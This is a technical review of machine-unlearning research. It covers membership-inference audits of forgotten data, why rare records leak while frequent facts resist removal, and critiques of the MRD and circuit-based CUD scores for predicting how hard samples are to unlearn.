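In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed this up by varying which samples share a forget set. They used a per-sample attack to find 600 "vulnerable" CIFAR-10 images, which the original model had strongly memorized, and 600 "protected" ones, which it had barely memorized. The table shows the attack's AUC after unlearning. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set.

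| Method | Random images | Vulnerable, unlearned alone | Vulnerable, unlearned with protected | Protected, unlearned with vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| GA+ | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The comparison between random and vulnerable images has the same problem as Wei and colleagues' results, because Naderloui and colleagues chose the vulnerable images for having leaked before unlearning. Comparing the second and third columns avoids this problem, since both cover the same images, starting from the same level. Under SCRUB and GA+, those images leaked much more when the model had to forget protected images at the same time. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a mixed batch produces an update too weak for the vulnerable images. That would be another reason to unlearn samples in groups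 with similar memorization. But the mixed forget set was also twice as large, the team tuned the methods separately for each setting, and these figures come from single runs.

Another of their experiments, averaged over ten runs, suggests that the choice of samples can matter more than the choice of attack. The score is the share of unlearned images an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of unseen ones. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of random images from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable images in a mixed set. The team's own attack identified only 1.7% of the same random images.

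Naderloui and colleagues also separate leakage from distance to the retrained model. They measure leakage by comparing forgotten and unseen samples within the unlearned model, and distance by comparing the unlearned model's output on forgotten samples with a retrained model's output on unseen ones. After unlearning with a method that prunes small weights, the attack identified only 1.4% of the vulnerable images in the leakage test but 23.3% in the distance test. The method also changed the model's behaviour on unseen images, which made the forgotten images harder to distinguish from them but did not make the model resemble a retrained one.

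Their tests on language models did not compare vulnerable and protected samples. They unlearned seven-word sequences from GPT-2 and the even smaller Pythia-70m and found substantial leakage, but they consider the attack too demanding to run on production models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, offer a less demanding audit that needs only one shadow model. It places each sample on a scale from 0, where the response relies only on what the model has learned in general, to 1, where the model still fits the sample fully. They replace yes-or-no attacks because an attack without a separate rule for each sample tends to mistake typical, easily predicted samples for training data. Such samples can look unforgotten even after exact retraining, which is relevant to any measure of difficulty.

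Audits that rely on attacks can also make the opposite error and make unlearning look better than it is. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed attack does not prove forgetting, because unlearned samples have different internal representations from samples the model never saw.

### Frequent facts and rare records

Krishnan and colleagues found that facts a model had seen more often were harder to unlearn, while Wei and colleagues found that rare data leaked more. These results are compatible because Krishnan and colleagues tested whether the model could still produce a fact, while a membership attack tests whether a particular record can be identified as training data.

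A toy model makes the difference clear. Suppose each record that mentions a fact has a probability $q$ of teaching it to the model, independently of the others. After $n$ records, the model knows the fact with probability

$$K(n) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $f$ of these records are in the forget set and $r$ are in the retain set, the original model knows the fact with probability $K(f+r)$ and the retrained model with probability $K(r)$. The difference between the two is what unlearning has to remove, and also what an attacker can detect. With $q = 0.1$:

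| Task | $f$ | $r$ | Original model | Retrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only record of a fact | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Delete one of 50 records | 1 | 49 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Remove a fact with 50 records | 50 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |

Deleting one email that contains the company's main phone number is like the second row, because there is little to remove or detect. An email with a private number that appears nowhere else is like the first row, and its presence is easier to detect. Krishnan and colleagues' task is like the third row, where more repetition means more to remove.

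The toy model leaves out wording. An email about a well-known fact may contain an unusual sentence or a typo, which an attack can detect even if the fact itself reveals nothing.

The two questions can also have different answers for the same sample. A model may refuse to state a fact while its abnormally high loss on the original text reveals that the text was in the forget set. A model that passes one test may still produce the fact when asked differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, unlearned TOFU authors from Llama 3 in English. The model then passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi in Devanagari script.

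The important factor in a benchmark is therefore how often the retain set repeats the content of the forget set. In TOFU, everything about a forgotten author is in the forget set, so $r$ is close to zero and extra exposure should make a fact both harder to suppress and easier to detect. In a collection of news articles or company emails, the retain set supports only some of the forgotten facts, so the hardest samples on one test may be the easiest on the other.

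## Predicting difficulty by perturbing the weights

Exposure and memorization help explain why some samples are hard to forget, but a developer with a finished model usually can't measure either. The four factors that Rizwan and colleagues found to track difficulty are known only after the unlearning run. A score computed from only the model and the text would let benchmark developers publish the difficulty of a forget set alongside the results. Feng and colleagues proposed such a score, Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD), in the same paper as their redraw experiments.

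Feng and colleagues make small random changes to a model's weights and regard text whose likelihood falls only slightly as deeply stored and hard to forget. They compare these changes to a mild brain injury, which tends to erase recent memories and spare old, well-established ones.

### The definition and its cost

Write $P_t(\theta) = \log p(x_t|x_{<t};\theta)$ for the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of a text. Let $\delta$ be random noise, with an independent normal value of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. For a text of $n$ tokens,

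$$\text{MRD}(x;\theta) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\delta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

Each term is the change in one token's log-probability as a fraction of its original value. Despite the name, a lower MRD means a sample is harder to forget.

Nobody can calculate the average over all possible noise exactly, so Feng and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling:

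1. Compute the log-probability of every token under the original weights.
2. Add one random draw of noise to the weights, recompute the log-probabilities, and add up the relative changes over the text.
3. Repeat this $K$ times with fresh noise and average the results.

They set $\sigma$ to $10^{-5}$ and $K$ to 200. In a separate test, the estimates fluctuated a lot when $K$ was small and became stable at about 50 draws.

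The method needs no gradients, and one noisy copy of the model can score every sample in the forget set, but scoring still takes a lot of compute. The paper estimates this compute as the number of samples times the number of weights and calls the overhead minimal, but this leaves out $K$. Scoring TOFU's 400 forget questions once takes 80,000 forward passes. Five epochs of gradient ascent on the same questions take 2,000 forward and backward passes, which is equivalent to about 6,000 forward passes because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward one. By these figures, one round of scoring takes around 13 times as much compute as the unlearning run.

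### Curvature in the theorem, slope in the algorithm

Feng and colleagues connect MRD to the shape of the likelihood around the trained weights. For small noise, a second-order expansion gives

$$P_t(\theta+\delta) \approx P_t(\theta) + \nabla P_t^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_t\,\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla P_t$ is the slope of the log-probability in each weight, and the Hessian $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes. The relative change is then

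$$\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)} \approx -\frac{\nabla P_t^\top\delta}{P_t(\theta)} - \frac{\delta^\top H_t\,\delta}{2P_t(\theta)}$$

Noise is as likely to push a weight up as down, so the slope term averages to zero. In the curvature term, the products of noise on two different weights also average to zero, while the squared noise on a single weight averages $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and its sum is the trace:

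$$\text{MRD} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Tr}(H_t)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

The published proof has two sign errors. It treats $P_t$ as always positive, but a log-probability is never positive. It also treats the trace as typically positive, but the trace is normally negative near a peak of the likelihood. The ratio of two negative numbers is positive, so the errors cancel and the result holds for text that the model has learned well.

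A more serious problem is the position of the absolute value. In the definition it comes after averaging over the noise. The algorithm printed in the paper takes the absolute value of each draw's total and then averages. Suppose a text has two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0, and the experimenter tries one draw of noise and its exact opposite:

| Weights | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum of relative changes |
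|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.50 | −2.0 | – |
| With noise | −0.55 | −2.1 | −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15 |
| With the opposite noise | −0.45 | −1.9 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

The definition averages −0.15 and 0.15 to give a score of 0, while the algorithm averages 0.15 and 0.15 to give 0.15.

The log-probabilities in this example move in a straight line, with slope but no curvature. The definition correctly gives zero for curvature, while the algorithm picks up the slope. For small noise, the algorithm's score is approximately

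$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\left\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\nabla P_t(\theta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right\rVert$$

which is the size of a gradient in which each token's contribution is divided by its log-probability. The slope term shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ and the curvature term in proportion to $\sigma^2$, so small noise favours the slope. At $\sigma = 10^{-5}$, the curvature term would be the larger of the two only if the summed traces were about 160,000 times the size of the summed gradient. The algorithm therefore mainly tracks gradient size, while the theorem is about curvature.

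Moving the absolute value to its proper place would not fully solve this. Averaging over 200 independent draws shrinks the slope term only to about a fourteenth of its size in one draw, and the remainder could still be much larger than the curvature term. Pairing each draw with its opposite would cancel the slope term exactly, as in the example.

If gradient size is what makes the score useful, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient directly, using about as much compute as three forward passes instead of 200.

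Another result in the paper fits neither the algorithm nor the definition. When Feng and colleagues set a "perturbation parameter" to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores of 20 samples stayed around 0.64. If this parameter scales the noise, raising it from 1 to 4 should multiply the algorithm's score by four and the definition's by sixteen. Either the parameter does something else or the noise was too large for the expansion to apply.

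### Probable text and long text

Feng and colleagues argue that high-probability text gets a low MRD and is therefore hard to forget. They reason as if $P_t$ were a probability, so that a likely token would have a large denominator and a small score. But $P_t$ is a log-probability, which approaches zero as the token becomes certain, so dividing by it makes a given change count for more when the token is more likely. A shift of 0.05 contributes 0.1 to the score if the token's log-probability starts at −0.5, and 5 if it starts at −0.01.

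A shift of 0.05 is much less likely for a nearly certain token, however, so the outcome depends on which shrinks faster. Consider a model choosing between the right token and a single rival. Its probability for the right token is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the gap between the raw scores of the two tokens. The slope of $\log p$ in $z$ is $1-p$, and its curvature has size $p(1-p)$. Dividing both by the size of the log-probability gives the token's sensitivity to noise in $z$:

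| Probability of the token | Log-probability | Slope, divided | Curvature, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.21 | 0.002 |

If noise moves $z$ equally for all tokens, both versions of MRD give likely tokens higher scores than unlikely ones, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues argue. Their claim could still hold if the raw scores of common text are unusually stable under noise, but the division by $P_t$ is no reason to expect it.

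Their measurements are consistent with this simple model. They sorted TOFU samples by four traits and computed the MRD of 40 of them. The table shows the reported averages and the word count of the paper's example answer for each group.

| Trait | MRD when low | MRD when high | Words when low | Words when high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic complexity | 0.31 | 1.00 | 5 | 46 |
| Frequency | 0.64 | 0.25 | 18 | 7 |
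| Rare words | 0.39 | 0.72 | 7 | 20 |
| Initial probability | 0.35 | 0.77 | 34 | 21 |

The paper's text links low scores to samples that are frequent or have a high initial probability, and high scores to samples that are complex or contain rare words. These claims match the table, except the one about initial probability, which contradicts it unless the two labels in that row are swapped.

Length may explain much of the rest. MRD adds up the changes over all tokens without dividing by their number, so a long answer tends to score higher and look easier to forget. The paper's example of a simple answer has five words, and its example of a complex one has 46. If the gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, the algorithm's score should grow with the square root of the length. Length alone would then make the scores of the example answers differ by factors of 3.0 for complexity,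 1.6 for frequency and 1.7 for rare words. The reported averages differ by factors of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.8. One example per group is too little to show whether length explains these differences, but the paper omits the obvious check of dividing each score by the number of tokens.

"Frequency" is also an odd trait to measure in TOFU, where the model sees every question equally often in fine-tuning. The example of a frequent question is where an author was born. TOFU includes that question for many of its authors, so the trait may reflect common wording. These comparisons show which texts get low scores, but not that those texts are harder to unlearn.

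### Flat and sharp memories

On the paper's reading of the theorem, a common sentence such as "The cat is sleeping" is hard to remove because it lies in a flat region, where noise barely affects its likelihood. This is consistent with the definition, since low curvature gives a low MRD. Most other research on curvature, however, links memorization to high curvature.

Earlier work found that the loss curves more sharply around individual memorized examples than around others. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) report that each memorized example is sharp in different directions, so the directions used for reciting text look flat when averaged over many examples. Editing out the flattest components of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model suppressed verbatim recitation. MRD scores one sample at a time, and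 for single samples memorization is linked to sharpness, so this average result does not support MRD.

In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between an image's curvature and the difficulty of making an image classifier forget it on CIFAR-10. They measure difficulty by estimating how far the weights would move if the image had not been in the training data. The paper defines one symbol as the ease of forgetting but later interprets high values of it as difficulty. Applying the original definition throughout would reverse the finding. However, a separate plot shows the estimated weight movement rising with curvature, which supports the interpretation that high-curvature images are harder to forget.

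*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looks at the loss along paths through weight space. The paths had more and higher barriers for a forget set labelled hard by the circuit-based CUD score than for one labelled easy. This is weaker evidence against MRD, because barriers along a path differ from curvature at one point, and the result depends on CUD's labels being right.

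Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "memorized". A model that never trained on "The cat is sleeping" would still find it likely, so the sentence has a memorization score close to zero. Like the "worst-case" images, it is hard to forget only in the sense that the unlearned model still predicts it. A private fact in one record may be sharp, and the model has to change more to match a retrained one. MRD could therefore rank the two texts correctly by leftover knowledge but in the wrong order by distance from the retrained model.

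### Ten samples per task

Feng and colleagues directly tested whether MRD predicts how many updates it takes to unlearn a sample. They computed MRD for the ten TOFU samples and ten WMDP samples in their update-counting experiment. Samples with a lower MRD needed more updates.

The paper shows this in a figure and gives no correlation. With ten samples, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.95. The three repeats make the update counts more reliable but don't add samples. The paper also makes no comparison with simpler predictors such as loss, text length or gradient size.

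Gradient size would be the most informative comparison, because it should predict the number of updates. A small step of length $s$ along a sample's gradient changes its log-probability by about $s$ times the size of that gradient, so samples with large gradients lose likelihood faster and reach the stopping threshold sooner. Since the algorithm mainly measures a rescaled gradient, MRD could predict update counts quite well even if curvature and depth of storage had nothing to do with it, in which case the score would be usable but its explanation would be wrong.

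*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested several such scores, but not MRD, on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The paper's own score estimates how distinctive a forget sample is, given the retain data. Computed before unlearning, it had rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.29 with how far the unlearned model ended up from the retrained model on each forget sample, and it did no better than chance for NPO on the smallest split. The sample's loss and the size of its gradient predicted this distance about as well. These modest correlations suggest that a gradient-based score is a weak predictor of distance from the retrained model, even if it predicts the number of updates.

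*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CUD, raises other objections to MRD. Cheng and colleagues computed MRD for all of TOFU and found that a large share of samples scored very low, so most counted as hard. This limits MRD's use for building forget sets of graded difficulty. MRD also correlated only weakly with CUD (−0.27). To put the two on the same scale, Cheng and colleagues assumed that MRD runs from 0 to 2, but its definition has no upper limit, and a long enough text could score above 2.

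They also argue that MRD is meaningful only if the experimenter keeps recomputing it during unlearning, because it describes the model's current weights. This objection is too broad, since Feng and colleagues' ten-sample test compared scores with the work that unlearning then required. But the score does change as the model forgets, which matters for how Feng and colleagues use it.

### Sampling by MRD, in two directions

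Feng and colleagues use MRD to decide how often to select each sample during unlearning. Their method is inspired by curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones, and is meant to favour samples that are easy to forget. It works with any of the usual losses. The version for gradient ascent is called curriculum gradient ascent.

The formula in the main text does the opposite. It assumes that sample $i$ needs $1/\text{MRD}_i$ updates and draws it with probability

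$$p_i = \frac{1/\text{MRD}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{MRD}_j}$$

A hard sample has a low MRD, so this formula draws hard samples more often. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead makes $p_i$ proportional to $\text{MRD}_i$, which does favour easy samples.

Under the paper's assumption, two samples with MRDs of 1 and 1/3 need one and three updates, respectively. This example also assumes that updating one sample has no effect on the other, and that each is selected exactly as often as its probability implies.

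| Sampling rule | Share of draws, easy | Share of draws, hard | Draws until both are forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 6 |
| Proportional to 1/MRD (main text) | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| Proportional to MRD (pseudocode) | 75% | 25% | 12 |

Under these assumptions, drawing hard samples more often saves time because those samples need more updates, while favouring easy ones wastes draws on samples the model has already forgotten.

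The paper also wrongly derives that its method is more efficient by a factor of about the number of samples in the forget set, which would be 400 for TOFU's 10% split. If all samples had the same MRD, weighted and uniform sampling would be the same procedure, yet the derivation would still give a 400-fold gain. The error is that it adds up the waiting times of all the samples under uniform sampling, although these times overlap. In the simple model above, the gain is the largest number of updates any sample needs divided by the average number, or 3/2 in the example.

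The method recomputes the scores at intervals, so unlearning a sample could change how often the method draws it later. In the two-token model, pushing a token's probability from 0.99 down to 0.01 lowers its slope score from 1.00 to 0.21. A sample that the model has just forgotten could therefore look harder than before. Under the pseudocode, the method would then draw that sample less often and move on to others, which is roughly the easy-to-hard order that Feng and colleagues intended. Under the formula in the main text, it would draw the sample more often and keep lowering its probability, even though the sample needs no more unlearning.

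The table compares four methods on TOFU's 10% split, with and without MRD-weighted sampling. Preference optimization (PO) is a form of refusal training. Scores are averages over five trials, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting, plain | Forgetting, weighted | Utility, plain | Utility, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.465 | 0.473 | 0.545 | 0.614 |
| GradDiff | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
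| PO | 0.769 | 0.795 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| NPO | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.801 |

The average gains, which the paper gives as percentages, are 1.12 percentage points in forgetting and 2.72 in utility. Most of each gain comes from a single method, with PO supplying about 60% of the gain in forgetting and gradient ascent over 60% of the gain in utility. The paper reports no standard deviations. Gradient ascent's scores varied so widely with the training seed in the test by Lanyon and colleagues that a seven-point gain for that method could be noise, and the smaller gains are even harder to distinguish from noise.

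The forgetting score is also a questionable target. It averages the error rate on the forget questions, the lack of word overlap with the original answers, and the AUC of a membership inference attack, and it treats a higher AUC as better. Weighted sampling raised GradDiff's AUC from 0.998 to 1.000, which MUSE would normally count as a privacy failure.

On WMDP, the largest change was for NPO, where accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 45.9% to 42.4%. The whole drop came from cybersecurity questions, where accuracy fell from 35.0% to 27.7%. Accuracy rose slightly in biology and chemistry, so the model forgot a little less there. The changes on Harry Potter text and toxic answers were mostly small and mixed.

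Even a reliable gain would only weakly support MRD as a measure of difficulty, because weighting changes how often each question is sampled, and random weights might help or hurt by a similar amount. Shuffling the scores among the samples or reversing the weighting would be an informative control. If MRD measures difficulty, the two formulas in the paper should give clearly different results, but Feng and colleagues report only one weighted version of each method. They also did not compare methods on forget sets with low and high MRD, so they have not yet shown that a harder set lowers results or changes which method does best.

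## Predicting difficulty from internal circuits

MRD perturbs all of a model's weights at once, so it can't show which parts of the model make a sample hard to forget. Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), a score from Cheng and colleagues, compares the internal connections that a model relies on for one sample with those it relies on for samples that were easy or hard to unlearn in trial runs.

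### Circuits and edge attribution

Each layer of a language model has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between the tokens of a text, and a feed-forward block, called an MLP, then processes the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a shared stream that all later components read, so the model is a network whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest part of this network that still behaves like the whole model on a given task.

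The direct way to find a circuit, the set of edges that matter for a task, is to change the value each edge carries, one edge at a time. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". An experimenter runs the model on the first phrase but replaces one edge's value with its value from the second. If the model then gives "are" a lower probability, the edge matters. This procedure, called activation patching, needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

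Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original input, $z'_u$ is its output on the altered input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. Suppose the output is a single number that changes from 2.0 to 0.5, and the gradient is −0.4. The score is $(0.5 - 2.0) \times (-0.4) = 0.6$, so replacing the edge's value should raise the loss by about 0.6. Scoring all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The edges with the largest absolute scores make up the circuit.

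The estimate is inexact because it treats the loss as linear. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP with activation patching on a small model. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP can also miss an important edge if the loss is flat at the original input. Hanna and colleagues therefore use a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.

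A model that has memorized an answer gives it a probability near 1, where the loss is nearly flat, so plain EAP is probably least accurate on strongly memorized samples. TOFU's questions also lack a natural altered version, such as "key" for "keys". Cheng and colleagues mention setting an activation to zero in such cases, but Hanna and colleagues cite advice against this because zero can be outside the activation's normal range and break the model even when the component is unimportant.

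### From anchor samples to a score

CUD takes four steps:

1. Adapt the two-level search for worst-case images to find samples whose loss ends up high after unlearning with a GradDiff-style loss (easy) or stays low (hard). Cheng and colleagues repeat this with five seeds and keep the samples that appear every time.
2. Extract one circuit for the easy samples and one for the hard samples from the original model. These are the two anchors.
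3. Extract the circuit of the sample to be scored, also from the original model. Each circuit becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which edges it contains.
4. Measure the sample's similarity to the easy anchor, $s_E$, and to the hard anchor, $s_H$, and compute

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

The score ranges from 0 for a circuit identical to the easy anchor to 1 for one identical to the hard anchor. A sample with a similarity of 0.6 to the easy anchor and 0.3 to the hard one scores $0.4/(0.4+0.7) = 0.36$, somewhat toward the easy end.

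The score depends only on relative distance, so a sample with a similarity of 0.9 to both anchors scores 0.5, as does one with a similarity of 0.1 to both. A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that the sample resembles both anchors or neither. If it resembles neither, the anchors provide little information about its difficulty.

The published search formulas also don't fix the number of samples to select. The image search did, but Cheng and colleagues replace that limit with a term meant to keep the sets small. Without the limit, the hard search reaches its minimum by selecting no samples. In the easy search, which looks for a maximum, the same term rewards larger sets. The experiments presumably fixed the size in some other way.

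Finding the anchors took about an hour for a forget set of 10%, and every sample then needs its own circuit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of compute and recommend computing CUD offline and only for the forget set.

### Easy and hard forget sets in TOFU

Cheng and colleagues tested the score by using it to build an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, which they compared with the default 10% split. They unlearned each set from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL, with the same settings. They mention five methods but report results and averages for only these four. The forgetting score is 100 minus the word overlap with the correct answers, so higher is better in every row.

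| Average over four methods | Default set | CUD-hard set | CUD-easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |
| Performance on the retain set | 66.7 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| General knowledge | 75.5 | 73.1 | 75.3 |

Every method produced the least forgetting on the hard set and the most on the easy set. Unlearning the hard set also lowered both measures of utility by 2.4 points, so its knowledge was harder to remove and harder to remove without damaging what the model should have kept. Unlearning the easy set improved performance on the retain set by 1.3 points and left general knowledge almost unchanged.

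This is clear evidence of a large level shift in a language model. GradDiff scored 50.4 on the easy set, higher than NPO (35.7) or SimNPO (47.9) scored on the hard set, even though both beat GradDiff on the default set.

The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues made language models forget users' film preferences from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. With GPT-2, the average forgetting score was 76.6 on the default set, 56.2 on the hard set and 83.5 on the easy set. Performance on the retain set fell from 69.2 to 53.3 with the hard set and rose to 80.9 with the easy one. A Llama 3 model gave similar results.

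It is less clear how much of the TOFU gap comes from unlearning, because the paper reports only one forgetting score before unlearning, 22.0, and doesn't separate the easy and hard sets. The default set gained 35.8 points from there. If the hard set had started at 7.9, because the model recalled those answers more exactly, it would have gained just as much and still finished 14.1 points behind the default set. Separate starting scores would show whether this happened, as they did for the rare emails in the privacy audits.

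The p-values don't help much either, because the paper marks the easy set's average change of −0.2 in general knowledge as significant at the 5% level in one table and gives it a p-value of 0.1 in another. The drops in forgetting on the hard set are much too large for this inconsistency to matter.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that TOFU's default forget set is of middling difficulty, because its CUD scores cover the whole range and closely match those of TOFU as a whole. This makes the set representative of TOFU, but doesn't show whether TOFU is hard compared with other data. The default set's forgetting score was also about four fifths of the way from the hard set's to the easy set's. Replacing the default set with the hard one changed the score by 14.1 points, while replacing it with the easy one changed it by only 3.3.

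Two checks support the score. The main results use cosine similarity, but two other similarity measures gave nearly the same gaps between hard and easy sets (45.0 and 61.5 with one, 47.2 and 60.2 with the other). When Cheng and colleagues found the anchors with UNDIAL's loss instead of GradDiff's, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the originals.

That last figure is good enough for comparing large groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about single samples. If both scores followed bell curves, only about half of the samples in the hardest tenth by one version would also be in the hardest tenth by the other.

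### Trial runs before the score

Cheng and colleagues present CUD as independent of the unlearning algorithm and available before any unlearning, but the second claim is true only of the sample being scored. CUD's anchors come from repeated unlearning runs, so a developer has to unlearn some samples to predict the difficulty of others. Cheng and colleagues also call prediction before unlearning a unique advantage of CUD, although MRD needs no unlearning runs.

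The anchors are also specific to one model. The list of edges from a 16-layer network doesn't correspond to the list from a 32-layer one, so each new architecture needs its own trial runs.

Those runs offer a simpler predictor, the loss of each candidate sample after a trial with GradDiff. If that loss predicted the results of other methods as well as CUD does, the circuits might still help explain difficulty but would add nothing to the prediction. Comparing CUD with this predictor would be a more demanding test than comparing it with the default set.

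There is better evidence that difficulty doesn't depend on the unlearning method. Although the anchors came from a GradDiff-style loss, GradDiff's forgetting score fell the least on the hard set, by 10.2 points, compared with 10.4 for UNDIAL, 17.6 for SimNPO and 18.3 for NPO. If the search had found only what is hard for GradDiff, GradDiff's score would more likely have fallen the most. But all four methods train on the model's output probabilities. RMU, which disturbs internal activations, would be a stronger test, but the paper describes it without including it in these results.

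The main test is also partly circular. The anchors and the test sets come from the same benchmark and the same model, and the paper does not say whether it kept the anchor samples out of the test sets. Because these samples helped define the anchor circuits, they are likely to get extreme scores and so be picked early for the hard or easy set. To the extent that the test sets contain anchors, the test would confirm that samples which resisted unlearning once will resist it again. Finding the anchors with one group of authors and testing on another would remove the problem.

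Even without that overlap, the test compares whole sets, so it doesn't show how well CUD predicts the outcome for a particular question, which a developer would need to know to treat samples differently.

### Shallow and deep circuits

Cheng and colleagues trace difficulty to the depth of the circuits. They list which edges appear more often in easy circuits and which appear more often in hard ones. Some are below, with the model's 16 MLPs numbered 0 to 15.

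| Edge | Share of easy circuits | Share of hard circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| MLP 2 → MLP 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
| MLP 2 → MLP 8 | 37.3% | 16.0% |
| MLP 6 → MLP 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| MLP 9 → output | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| MLP 10 → output | 37.3% | 45.3% |

All ten edges on the easy list end at MLP 8 or earlier. Nine of the ten on the hard list end at MLP 10 or later, or feed the output directly. The proposed explanation is that the model answers easy questions with shallow processing that unlearning can disrupt locally, while hard questions depend on late stages closely tied to its final decisions.

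The paper calls these edges "unique" to one group, but all twenty occur in both groups. The percentages are all multiples of 1/75, so each group probably contains 75 circuits. A gap of 8 points is then about one standard error, and a gap of 24 points about three. Since the lists pick out large differences from a huge number of possible edges, chance could produce some individual gaps this large, but it is less likely to explain the consistent difference in depth.

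Cheng and colleagues also found that easy circuits reuse a small set of edges, while hard circuits spread over many rarer ones. They infer that each hard sample has a diffuse, redundant representation. But the edge counts pool circuits from many samples, so they would look just as diffuse if each hard sample had a compact circuit that differed from the others.

Wording might also account for some of the difference. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave GPT-2 small the same grammar task in different sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. If TOFU's hard questions tend to be phrased differently from its easy ones, CUD could be detecting the phrasing. It is uncertain how serious this problem is, because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*,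 found that circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical.

The choice of attribution method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits of attention heads and MLPs in five models. Circuits from two attribution methods on the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. MLPs made up about 4% of the components in one Llama model but as much as 41% of a circuit. The prominence of MLPs on Cheng and colleagues' lists may therefore have little to do with unlearning.

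Méloux and colleagues found similar instability in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model used in the TOFU test. On one task, changing the settings of EAP-IG reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. In GPT-2 small, an edge's EAP score also varied more between inputs, relative to its average, than the edge's exact effect did. CUD depends on real differences between inputs, but this extra variation is approximation error. A score based on one sample's circuit cannot average this error out over other samples.

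Even an accurate measure of overlap is an imperfect guide to how a model works. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds" are "gems") and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. They conclude that moderate overlap does little to predict whether one circuit can perform another's task. CUD also counts every edge equally, although some, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP, are often crucial.

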